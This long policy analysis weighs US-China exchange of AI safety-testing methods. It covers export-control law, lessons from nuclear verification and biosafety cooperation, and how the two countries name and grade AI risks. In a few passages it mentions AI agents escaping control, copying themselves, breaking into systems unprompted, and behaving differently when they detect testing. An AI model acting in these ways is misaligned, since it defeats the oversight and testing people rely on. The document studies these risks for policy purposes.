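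According to Cai, China would not accept a process in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to them, or treat one country's test results as if they were international standards. She also says safety testing should not become a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or "core engineering parameters". She is still open to exchanging terms and methods. Bessent's plan to spread American guardrails around the world is close to what she rules out.

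Other Chinese scholars make similar suggestions. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow topics, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, a dialogue on terminology, and joint or parallel exercises that work through AI emergencies. She worries, among other things, that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants detailed frameworks for assessing risk, starting from the consensus on nuclear weapons, and joint assessment of dangers such as agents that escape control. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the AI Safety China newsletter issue that collects these views, cautions that they are not government policy. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao again calls for joint discussions on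 evaluation and safety testing, and a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) suggests joint approaches to safety assessment and red teaming.

Chinese officials have been vaguer. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Afterwards, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In October the commerce ministry said that China favored dialogue based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit to deal with the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. These statements don't commit China to exchanging testing methods, but they are compatible with an exchange that looks like one between equals.

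China's draft export-control list gives a better idea of what Beijing considers sensitive. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed the 23 AI entries mentioned earlier, which cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require licenses to export AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, Xinhua reported. The ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

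The ministry justified the controls on malicious code partly by the danger that attackers could use the technology against China's own infrastructure and government systems. American officials have the same fear about their own systems. A scaffold that is very good at getting models to find and exploit flaws would probably fall under the Chinese controls, and it is also what an American agency would least want to share. The two governments might therefore agree quite easily on what to leave out of an exchange on offensive cyber work.

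Beijing may also want to hide how far behind it is. Kimmel, the former US diplomat who polled experts on the talks, compares China's AI policy with its nuclear policy, where it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position. Suspicion of American motives adds to Beijing's reluctance. According to Fudan University, Cai said in August that an American campaign against Chinese high technology began in Trump's first term and has intensified since. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media have accused Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A Chinese official who believes this would see an American request for test results as an attempt to gather intelligence.

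### The arguments for holding back

Public advocates of restraint mostly focus on other issues, such as chips, model access or a slowdown in AI development. Kimmel describes "one vocal camp" of China skeptics but names no one in it. The case against sharing testing methods therefore has to be pieced together from what several people have said about related questions.

The most technical argument for holding back is that a good test is also a development target. As Bucknall and colleagues noted, developers can use it to see which of their attempts worked. The connection is more direct in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Software can automatically score the hacking puzzles from the worked example, so a set written to measure hacking skill could be used to train it with little modification. This is a strong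 reason to withhold tasks, environments and scoring code, but it gives little reason to withhold advice on how many tasks to use or how to report a failed run, since a developer can't train a model on a reporting guideline.

A developer that knew a test could also train a model to pass it while leaving the model's other behavior unchanged. The two House chairs warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. If they are right, the United States has a reason to keep some tests to itself. But evaluators can do this with a held-out benchmark, and they can describe in general terms how they build one without revealing its contents.

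A broader objection is that the leading country gives more than it gets. In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, The Daily Signal reported. Supporters of exchange partly agree. Sheehan describes technical research on frontier safety as a newer field in China, and Knight and Singer write that cooperation is only as valuable as the technical infrastructure each side brings.

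Supporters of exchange argue that China has knowledge to offer. Knight and Singer point out that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models across seven areas of frontier risk in 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Sheehan adds that China has spent four years building the world's most detailed system of AI regulation, and that the next advance in testing may well come from China. More fundamentally, the two sides don't need to share equal amounts. If the aim is for Chinese developers to catch dangerous models before release, the United States can give more than it receives and still gain, as long as what it gives does little to improve Chinese AI capabilities.

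The size of the American lead in model capability matters less to this debate than both sides tend to assume. Bloomberg Intelligence put top Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Skeptics of exchange can take the narrower gap as a reason to guard every remaining advantage, while supporters can argue that there is less left to protect and more Chinese capability that needs testing. But these figures measure what the models can do, not which country is better at testing them, and the lead in testing is what an exchange of methods would put at risk.

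President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. This argument against a pause applies to testing methods only if sharing them would delay American developers or speed up Chinese ones. In the same report, Bessent called it very important for the two leading AI powers to move from opacity toward more transparency, so one administration can evidently protect its lead and still talk to China.

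Another worry is that China will use safety talks to bargain for chips. According to Knight and Singer, the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva meeting was more interested in foreign policy and chip controls than in technical risk. Sheehan thinks that a country that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and that Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. Similarly, MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants much tighter export controls, as saying that tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety and that the dialogue should exclude export controls. But McGuire wants more from the dialogue than MacCarthy and Schonander do. He would like agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

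This separation has held at least once, when the September talks in New York kept chip controls off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese scholars also fear that the two issues will be linked. Cai warns against using AI security as a blanket reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

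The hardest objection to answer is about intent. A country can use a method for finding software flaws to protect itself by patching them, or to endanger others by stockpiling them. Kimmel points to the 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, and neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. Skeptics also suspect that Beijing wants drawn-out talks so it can look responsible while conceding nothing.

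Sheehan replies that the exchange does not require trust. A Chinese official's assurance that a test exists proves little, but many hours of technical conversation often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Each government can combine this evidence of the other's understanding with what it knows about the other's interests. MacCarthy and Schonander's format also avoids a repeat of 2015, because it involves no promises that either side could break. Neither reply covers methods that would do damage if the recipient misused them. When deciding whether to share such methods, the sender has to assume the worst about the recipient's intent. Any meeting, whatever its subject, also gives intelligence services an opportunity to approach or spy on the participants.

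James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, takes a position between the two camps. At a Brookings event in October, he rejected arms control as a framework for AI because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject. At the same event, Sheehan proposed two harder topics: how to test for loss of control, and how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. He also asked how evaluators can build environments that a model cannot escape, which the Hugging Face incident has made a practical question for both countries.

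### What the law already permits

The Export Administration Regulations, the US Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods and know-how, do not apply to published information. Published information is unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. A paper on an open website qualifies, and so does a talk at a conference that any interested person can attend. Presenting new material in a closed briefing for a foreign delegation does not make it public.

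An American institute could remove most legal doubt about sharing a reporting guideline by posting it online before meeting with Chinese counterparts. This is safe only for knowledge that nobody could use to cause harm, because criminals can read the website too.

The US Commerce Department requires a license to share unpublished know-how only for certain technologies, recipients and uses. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the likely Chinese partners for safety work, to its Entity List, so exporters need a license to give the academy anything the export regulations cover.

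The exclusion for published information doesn't cover access to closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented extension of export controls to models and to the provision of access to them. The government has since eased the restrictions, but the order showed that it can impose them on a single company overnight.

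China's draft list has a similar exemption for technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Exports for international standard-setting, or for joint research that uses foreign resources, would qualify for nearly automatic licenses. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet would not count as exporting its technology, but installing the model abroad would. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that exporters must judge for themselves whether this rule applies to them, so a cautious institute may well decide to share nothing.

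Other Chinese laws affect evaluators. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out in their guide *AI 企业出海（三）* that dual-use technology also falls under a separate export-control regime, which only partly overlaps with the list. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires exporters of "important data" to go through a security assessment. Vulnerability rules from the same year bar anyone from giving information about undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Sharing a transcript abroad in which a model discovers a new flaw could easily break that rule.

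The effects of China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, are harder to predict because officials have considerable discretion over what to classify. The law covers science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. It also requires agencies to protect data that becomes secret only when combined with other data, so Chinese officials have a legal reason to worry about what several individually harmless documents reveal together. A Chinese evaluator will need permission to discuss unpublished government tests, while discussing a published national standard carries much less risk.

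Both legal systems thus favor material that is already public, and a first exchange could stay almost entirely within the two exemptions. It would be valuable because participants could explain what published methods often omit, including why the developers chose a method and what went wrong along the way. But those explanations may be unpublished, so participants would need to clear them beforehand.

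### The facts in dispute

People disagree partly because they weigh accidents and deliberate attacks differently, and no experiment will settle that. Several other disputed points are factual.

The case for helping Chinese developers test their models is much stronger if they would act on a worrying result. When Shanghai AI Laboratory reported biological and chemical risks in most of the models it tested, anyone could have tracked whether the developers of those models changed their safeguards or delayed later releases. If developers routinely ignore such findings, better tests will do little for anyone's safety.

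Researchers could also measure how much a testing technique adds to a model's dangerous abilities, and how much of that gain remains if they share only the general idea. Sheehan's 25 and 2 are hypothetical, and real numbers will vary with the technique, so a figure for statistical advice can't be used to estimate one for hacking prompts.

The camps also make different assumptions about what the other country already knows. American evaluators have published a great deal, and a Chinese laboratory that has read it all would learn little from hearing it again in talks. Nobody outside the two governments and the leading companies can say how much useful testing knowledge remains unpublished, or which country has more of it.

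## Whether nuclear and biosafety exchanges shared safety methods without revealing weapons secrets

Nuclear rivals have been deciding how much to tell each other about safety since the 1960s. The US government told the Soviet Union about locks that stop unauthorized people from firing a nuclear weapon, and later let Soviet scientists measure an American test explosion. American weapons laboratories helped Russia and China guard their nuclear material, and an American laboratory trained Chinese virologists to handle dangerous pathogens. All these exchanges rested on the assumption that safety knowledge can be shared without helping the other side build better weapons. The assumption held up best where the two sides wrote down in advance exactly what they would exchange. It is much harder to check where scientists visited each other for years.

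### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. It guards against thieves and rogue officers. It also protects the enemy, because an unauthorized launch could start a war that neither government wanted.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers who understood the principle could work out how to fit a lock to their own warheads, so the Americans didn't have to describe American warheads.

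China asked for similar help about twenty years later, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited its nuclear test site in the early 1980s and brought home a request for PAL technology. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty bans giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping countries without them to make them, but China had tested a bomb in 1964 and counted as a nuclear-weapon state. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have obtained help with PALs from Russia.

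Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that a technology's complexity affects whether one country can safely transfer it to a rival. A government can share a simple safety device as a general idea, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. The recipient's engineers then need long contact with the people who have that knowledge, and each visit risks revealing something sensitive. Such transfers therefore depend on scientists who already know and trust each other. For example, designers built later permissive action links (PALs) deep into the weapon to make them hard to bypass, so explaining one properly would reveal a good deal about how the weapon is armed.

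Unless China wanted a modern PAL, law and politics must have mattered more than complexity in its case, because the basic idea of a PAL was no harder to explain in the 1980s than in the 1960s. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supports Ding's point about relationships. It also concludes from the PAL case that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

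### Measuring each other's test explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States checked Soviet tests by measuring seismic waves outside the Soviet Union and using a formula to estimate the yield from their strength. It had based the formula on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. In colder, more stable ground, the same explosion produces stronger waves, so the formula overestimated the yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, which the formula put at 300.

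The US government corrected for this only partly, and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s. The obvious remedy was for the Soviets to reveal the true yields of a few past explosions so the Americans could calibrate their formula. But the Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that requires inspectors at the test site. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments measure how fast this happens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

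The equipment could also have picked up secrets. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains that the cables tend to detect the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and analyzing the pulse in detail would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design and performance. Inspectors would also spend about ten weeks at the site and watch the preparations. They would need to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, because the canister's size and shape can distort the reading.

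American engineers designed CORRTEX equipment not to record the sensitive part of the pulse. The United States could require the same of Soviet equipment in Nevada, along with metal enclosures that block stray signals. Governments generally avoid using chemical analysis of the radioactive debris to monitor treaties. It can measure yield precisely, but it may require some knowledge of the bomb's design and can reveal more.

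In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which they would test their methods of measuring yield on one explosion in each country. The agreement and its annex ran to 105 pages. Each country exploded its own bomb, although the Soviets had originally suggested that each supply the bomb for the test on the other's territory. The visitors would then have known roughly what yield to expect from their own design, and could have checked both methods against it. Without that independent figure, the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield.

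The Nevada explosion on August 17, 1988 embarrassed the Americans. The planned yield was about 140 kilotons, and seismic measurements reportedly agreed, but the two CORRTEX readings were slightly above 150 and slightly above 160. Lamb calculates that there was only about one chance in 300 of two such readings if the yield really was 140 and CORRTEX was as accurate as the State Department said. The Soviet news agency pointed out that, by America's preferred method of measurement, the test had exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. On the day of the Soviet test in September, the White House still said the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988).

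Van der Vink and Paine object mainly to the politics behind CORRTEX. The method works only when the testing country announces an explosion and lets inspectors prepare for it, so it can't catch secret tests. They argue that some officials promoted it for that reason, to draw attention away from a complete test ban. They also report that the US government refused to publish the yields of the Soviet test in the experiment and of five earlier Soviet tests, although the Soviet government had given permission. Independent American scientists who wanted to check the seismic method therefore lacked figures that both governments had.

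Export controls had stopped an earlier attempt to improve the measurements. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan and the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports, so it decided it couldn't supply the equipment.

The experiment helped the two countries ratify the treaty in 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. It was also the first time scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories had worked together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered the personal contact with American physicists a more important result than the monitoring procedures. The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to the site in Kazakhstan,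 the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported.

### Showing a yes or no instead of the measurement

Inspecting a warhead is harder than measuring an explosion. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. The radiation it emits depends on the object's materials and how its parts fit together. A measurement good enough to prove the warhead is real could therefore reveal critical design information, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* explains.

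An information barrier is a device that makes the secret measurement inside a closed box and displays only the verdict, for example with a green or red light. Some barriers record the radiation from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then compare other objects with this template. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) presents a prototype of this kind with a low-resolution gamma-ray detector and a small single-board computer. Its designers used as few components as possible and meant it as a cheap platform for researchers to compare approaches. They did not yet propose using it on classified objects.

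The warhead's owner and the inspector both have to trust the box that checks the warhead. The owner worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green every time. If either takes the box away to examine it, the other has a new reason to be suspicious. A box with few parts is easier for both to check.

Physicists have also looked for ways to avoid recording the secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method that Alexander Glaser and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2014. The owner first adds a hidden number of counts to each detector in a set, and the inspector then sends neutrons through the object toward them. In an example with invented numbers, the owner wants every detector to reach 1,000. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons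 reach one detector and 450 reach another, the owner starts them at 700 and 550. A real warhead then brings both to about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape. If someone has removed material, some detectors give a different total.

The owner could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly picks which set of detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which on the object under test. Glaser and colleagues' calculations indicate that the method can detect missing material without revealing any information about a genuine warhead.

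Evaluators could try something similar with AI by running a secret test in a secure environment and releasing only whether the model passed. Limiting the output this way would protect less than it does for warheads, though. Everyone already knows that a nuclear power has warheads, so confirming that a container holds one reveals little. Confirming that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks would disclose the very capability the government wanted to keep secret.

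### Guarding nuclear material in Russia and China

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons, material and experts were left in a country in economic and political turmoil. The US government paid for a large program to help secure them. Three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began working directly with their Russian counterparts. To make theft hard to commit and easy to notice, they shared ways to protect nuclear material, control access to it and keep accurate inventories, all of which a country can learn without learning how to design a warhead.

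The laboratories also did basic physics together, including fusion research that used explosives to produce powerful electrical pulses. According to Hecker, this built enough trust for more sensitive security work. The scientists could do this work partly because they worked as equals. The Americans had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviets 715, so neither side depended on the other for its basic knowledge of weapons. Most of the American security assistance ended in 2014, as relations collapsed over Ukraine.

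China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests and had more to learn, which made Washington more cautious. Cooperation began on the civilian side in 1984, when American laboratories started training Chinese specialists to measure nuclear material without damaging it and to keep track of it. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories. Chinese scientists with this training set up accounting systems for nuclear material, first at the country's two nuclear power plants.

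Contact with China's weapons designers was more delicate. In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. His hosts suggested eight areas for joint work, several of which, such as shock waves, computational physics and laser fusion, are also useful to weapons scientists. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, as he had in Russia, but the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. A committee with members from six government bodies supervised it. The largest joint activity was a week-long demonstration in June 1998, near the end of the program, which showed Chinese officials how to combine the protective technologies into one system.

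The Americans also learned from these contacts. Agnew took rock samples from his visit to the test site back to Los Alamos, where scientists wanted to know how well the site's ground carried seismic waves. Three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 worked with foreign intelligence analysts, and their hosts knew it. Discussions about safety were revealing too. By 1994 the Americans had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accident that set off the explosives at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. They also thought China hadn't yet adopted explosives that are hard to set off by accident. A Chinese official who asked for help with either problem would have been admitting a weakness in the arsenal.

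The Chinese hosts could still keep secrets. The week Hecker's delegation visited, the academy conducted a nuclear test elsewhere in the country without telling the visitors. The test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, according to a 2025 history of the Chinese program by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites.

### The Cox Report and what China learned

The exchange with China's weapons laboratories ended because of an espionage scandal. In 1995 an informant gave a CIA office in Taiwan evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology, and that October the committee began investigating the American nuclear laboratories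 as well. In a classified report completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

The theft of some secrets is well established. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence and found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W88. The panel thought this had probably helped Chinese designers focus on the most promising approaches, but that they had more likely used it to inform their own designs than to copy American warheads. Scholars at Stanford University criticized the Cox Report more sharply, saying that some important facts were wrong and several conclusions unwarranted.

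The public evidence doesn't show that the secrets leaked through the exchange. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying for China, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but says that nobody has proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Hecker directed the laboratory for most of the period in question, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The Jeremiah panel had less reason to defend the laboratories, and it too advised the government not to give up scientific contacts, which could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation.

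The most uncomfortable evidence for supporters of exchange comes from Hecker himself, who believes that China cared less about particular weapons secrets than about how the United States organized its science. Chinese visitors studied how American laboratories worked. Scientists who had trained in the West later brought home better experimental discipline and knew how to check computer models against experiments. The Chinese academy rebuilt itself along American lines and became much stronger. Much of this knowledge came from universities and published work, so the official exchange probably contributed only a small part. But screening only for classified facts would not have stopped such knowledge from being shared, and it may have been worth more to China's weapons program than a stolen drawing.

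American restrictions also couldn't stop other countries from sharing more. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in the early 1990s. In May 1993 a Russian team traveled to the Chinese academy for experiments to calibrate pressure sensors useful in weapons development. This cooperation continued for decades and focused on science relevant to weapons, whereas the American program had focused on security.

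After the Cox Report, China cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years. When both sides wanted to resume, a Chinese general insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The weapons laboratories never restored their direct program.

Civilian cooperation recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. A joint training center for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes that China's weapons facilities also benefited, through their contacts with Chinese civilian institutes, but Americans can't tell how much because they lost access. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that official engagement on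 nuclear security has since stalled again (NTI 2026). In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from the two countries together at the training center.

### Biosafety training and the Wuhan laboratory

In 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology opened China's first laboratory with the highest level of biological containment, which it had built with French help. Some of its scientists trained at a similar laboratory in Galveston, Texas, and the American and Chinese science academies held workshops on laboratory safety. People who work at this level must learn to use pressurized suits, decontaminate equipment and respond to accidents. Much of this is hard to convey in writing, so trainees practice it under supervision.

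A permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear warhead, doesn't make the bomb more powerful, but training people to work safely with deadly viruses lets them do research they would otherwise have had to avoid. The training therefore makes each experiment less dangerous but may increase the number of dangerous experiments.

In early 2018, American diplomats who had visited the Wuhan laboratory warned Washington that it had too few trained staff to operate safely, and suggested giving it more support. Their cables became public in 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun in Wuhan. Supporters of cooperation could argue from them that the United States should have provided more training, while critics saw a warning that it should never have helped the institute, particularly since American grants had also paid for research there on bat coronaviruses.

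The origin of the pandemic remains disputed, and even if the virus did come from a laboratory, that would not show whether American training had made the accident more or less likely. The dispute did show that the cooperation gave the Americans no reliable way to get records when they wanted to investigate. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years after it failed to hand over documents about its research. An executive order in May 2025 ended federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in China.

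### What carries over to AI testing

The Joint Verification Experiment is the most useful model for an exchange on AI testing. The two governments listed what each side would measure and considered what else the equipment might pick up. Evaluators could likewise check whether any field in a shared reporting template, such as the computing budget, would reveal more than they intend. They should also record everything they hand over. The nuclear exchange ended after the Cox Report appeared because of suspicion about secrets that may have leaked in some other way. A good record would have helped the laboratories respond to that suspicion, though it would not have satisfied every critic.

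Tacit knowledge gives less protection in AI than in nuclear engineering. A country that obtains a drawing of a lock still has to manufacture it and fit it to a weapon, whereas someone who receives a good scaffold can run it the same day, because the code and prompts already contain much of its makers' know-how. Evaluators have some skills that are hard to write down, such as recognizing when a low score comes from a poor test rather than a weak model. They could teach these in person, but as with the visits to Los Alamos, it would be hard to know afterwards exactly what the visitors had learned.

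Unlike guards and inventories, which don't improve a warhead, elicitation techniques can also help an attacker. RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk management protocols or incident reporting, so that it doesn't advance China's AI capabilities. That would rule out some low-risk technical exchanges, such as advice on calculating error bars.

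American nuclear scientists also had clearer rules about what they could say. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, and the laboratories had decades of experience applying that law. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a particular prompt or test result is sensitive.

The US government also owned the nuclear laboratories, so a letter from a State Department official in July 1994 was enough to authorize the program with China. Much of the corresponding AI knowledge belongs to companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it from each other. A company that explained its best testing methods to a Chinese delegation could expect its American competitors to learn of them too. Officials may therefore need the companies to agree on what they are all willing to reveal.

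## Whether risk categories and terminology reveal threat priorities

In the Chinese commentary on the planned dialogue, agreement on how to classify and grade risks came first. Names for risks are mostly the safest thing the two countries could share, but a risk taxonomy, an organized list of dangers, can contain much more than names.

### From a name to a weak point

Take an invented case, AI-enabled attacks on a country's power grid. A government could describe the danger at four levels of detail.

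| Level | Description | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cyber misuse | Almost nothing |
| Capability | Attacking industrial control equipment without expert help | The government has thought about physical infrastructure, as most have |
| Threshold | Novices with the model do as well as professionals without it | Roughly where the government thinks AI help becomes dangerous |
| Threat model | Criminals often get into grid operators' office networks but can't get from there to the equipment that controls the power | Which obstacle currently protects the grid |

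The threat model is by far the most sensitive because it identifies the step at which attackers now fail. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and attackers succeed 80% of the time at three of them but only 5% of the time at the fourth. The whole attack then succeeds about 2.6% of the time (0.8³ × 0.05). Perfecting one of the easy steps would raise this only to 3.2%, but getting the hard step to work 50% of the time would raise it to about 26%. A rival who knew only the domain or the capability would have to work out which step to improve.

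Evaluators need the same analysis, since a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind sets thresholds by analyzing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then finding the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. A developer that works this way can publish the thresholds and keep the detailed paths private.

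Researchers can also publish general paths from hazard to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Such a path becomes sensitive when someone adds real targets and failure rates.

### What both countries already publish

American lists of AI risks are short and concentrate on severe harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, singled out cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI that June, it told the center to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Companies also list dangers from the AI itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and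 loss of control. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misuse, for AI that does machine learning research, and for misalignment.

China's main public list of AI risks is much longer. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), divides risks into flaws in the technology, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. The listed risks include false answers, biased training data, robots that injure people, and emotional dependence on machines. The cyber section describes attackers who tell AI in ordinary language to carry out complex attacks, and agents that break into systems without being told to while pursuing a legitimate task.

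The framework's list of risks has grown as the technology has developed. Version 2.0 added CBRN misuse and effects on the labor market (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Version 3.0 focuses more on agents and AI in physical machines, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen added that the framework is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a guide.

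In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, published the Chinese document most similar to an American company's framework. Their frontier risk framework uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory's tests under it covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and several ways AI could escape control, such as copying itself.

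Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control already appear in public documents from both countries, so naming them in a meeting would reveal nothing new.

Grading the risks will be harder than naming them. TC260 grades a risk by how capable the AI is, where people use it and how widely. American developers mostly look at what a model can do. A very capable model with few users could therefore rank high on an American scale and lower on a Chinese one, even if both governments agreed about the facts.

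### Where the words match and where they don't

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' terms. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two authors then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled differences between their ratings by discussion.

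The ratings show strong agreement between the United States and China on two risks: unreliable systems, and users not getting enough information about the AI they deal with. Agreement was moderate on bias, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about governance, where the ratings were strong only for using AI to improve safety and for bringing companies, officials and experts together.

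Some of the moderate ratings hide large differences in meaning. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order called for assessing how much AI would help someone build a chemical weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet. Evaluators in both countries would report that they had tested for chemical risks, but a Chinese evaluator could therefore fail a model for repeating a textbook, while an American evaluator might pass it because the textbook was already available.

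The study covers an earlier period. Its American passages came largely from Biden's order, and its Chinese documents predate all three versions of TC260's framework. China has since written more about weapons and loss of control, so agreement on dangerous capabilities is probably stronger now. The ratings also depend on the researchers' judgment, and the researchers did not calculate how often independent coders would agree.

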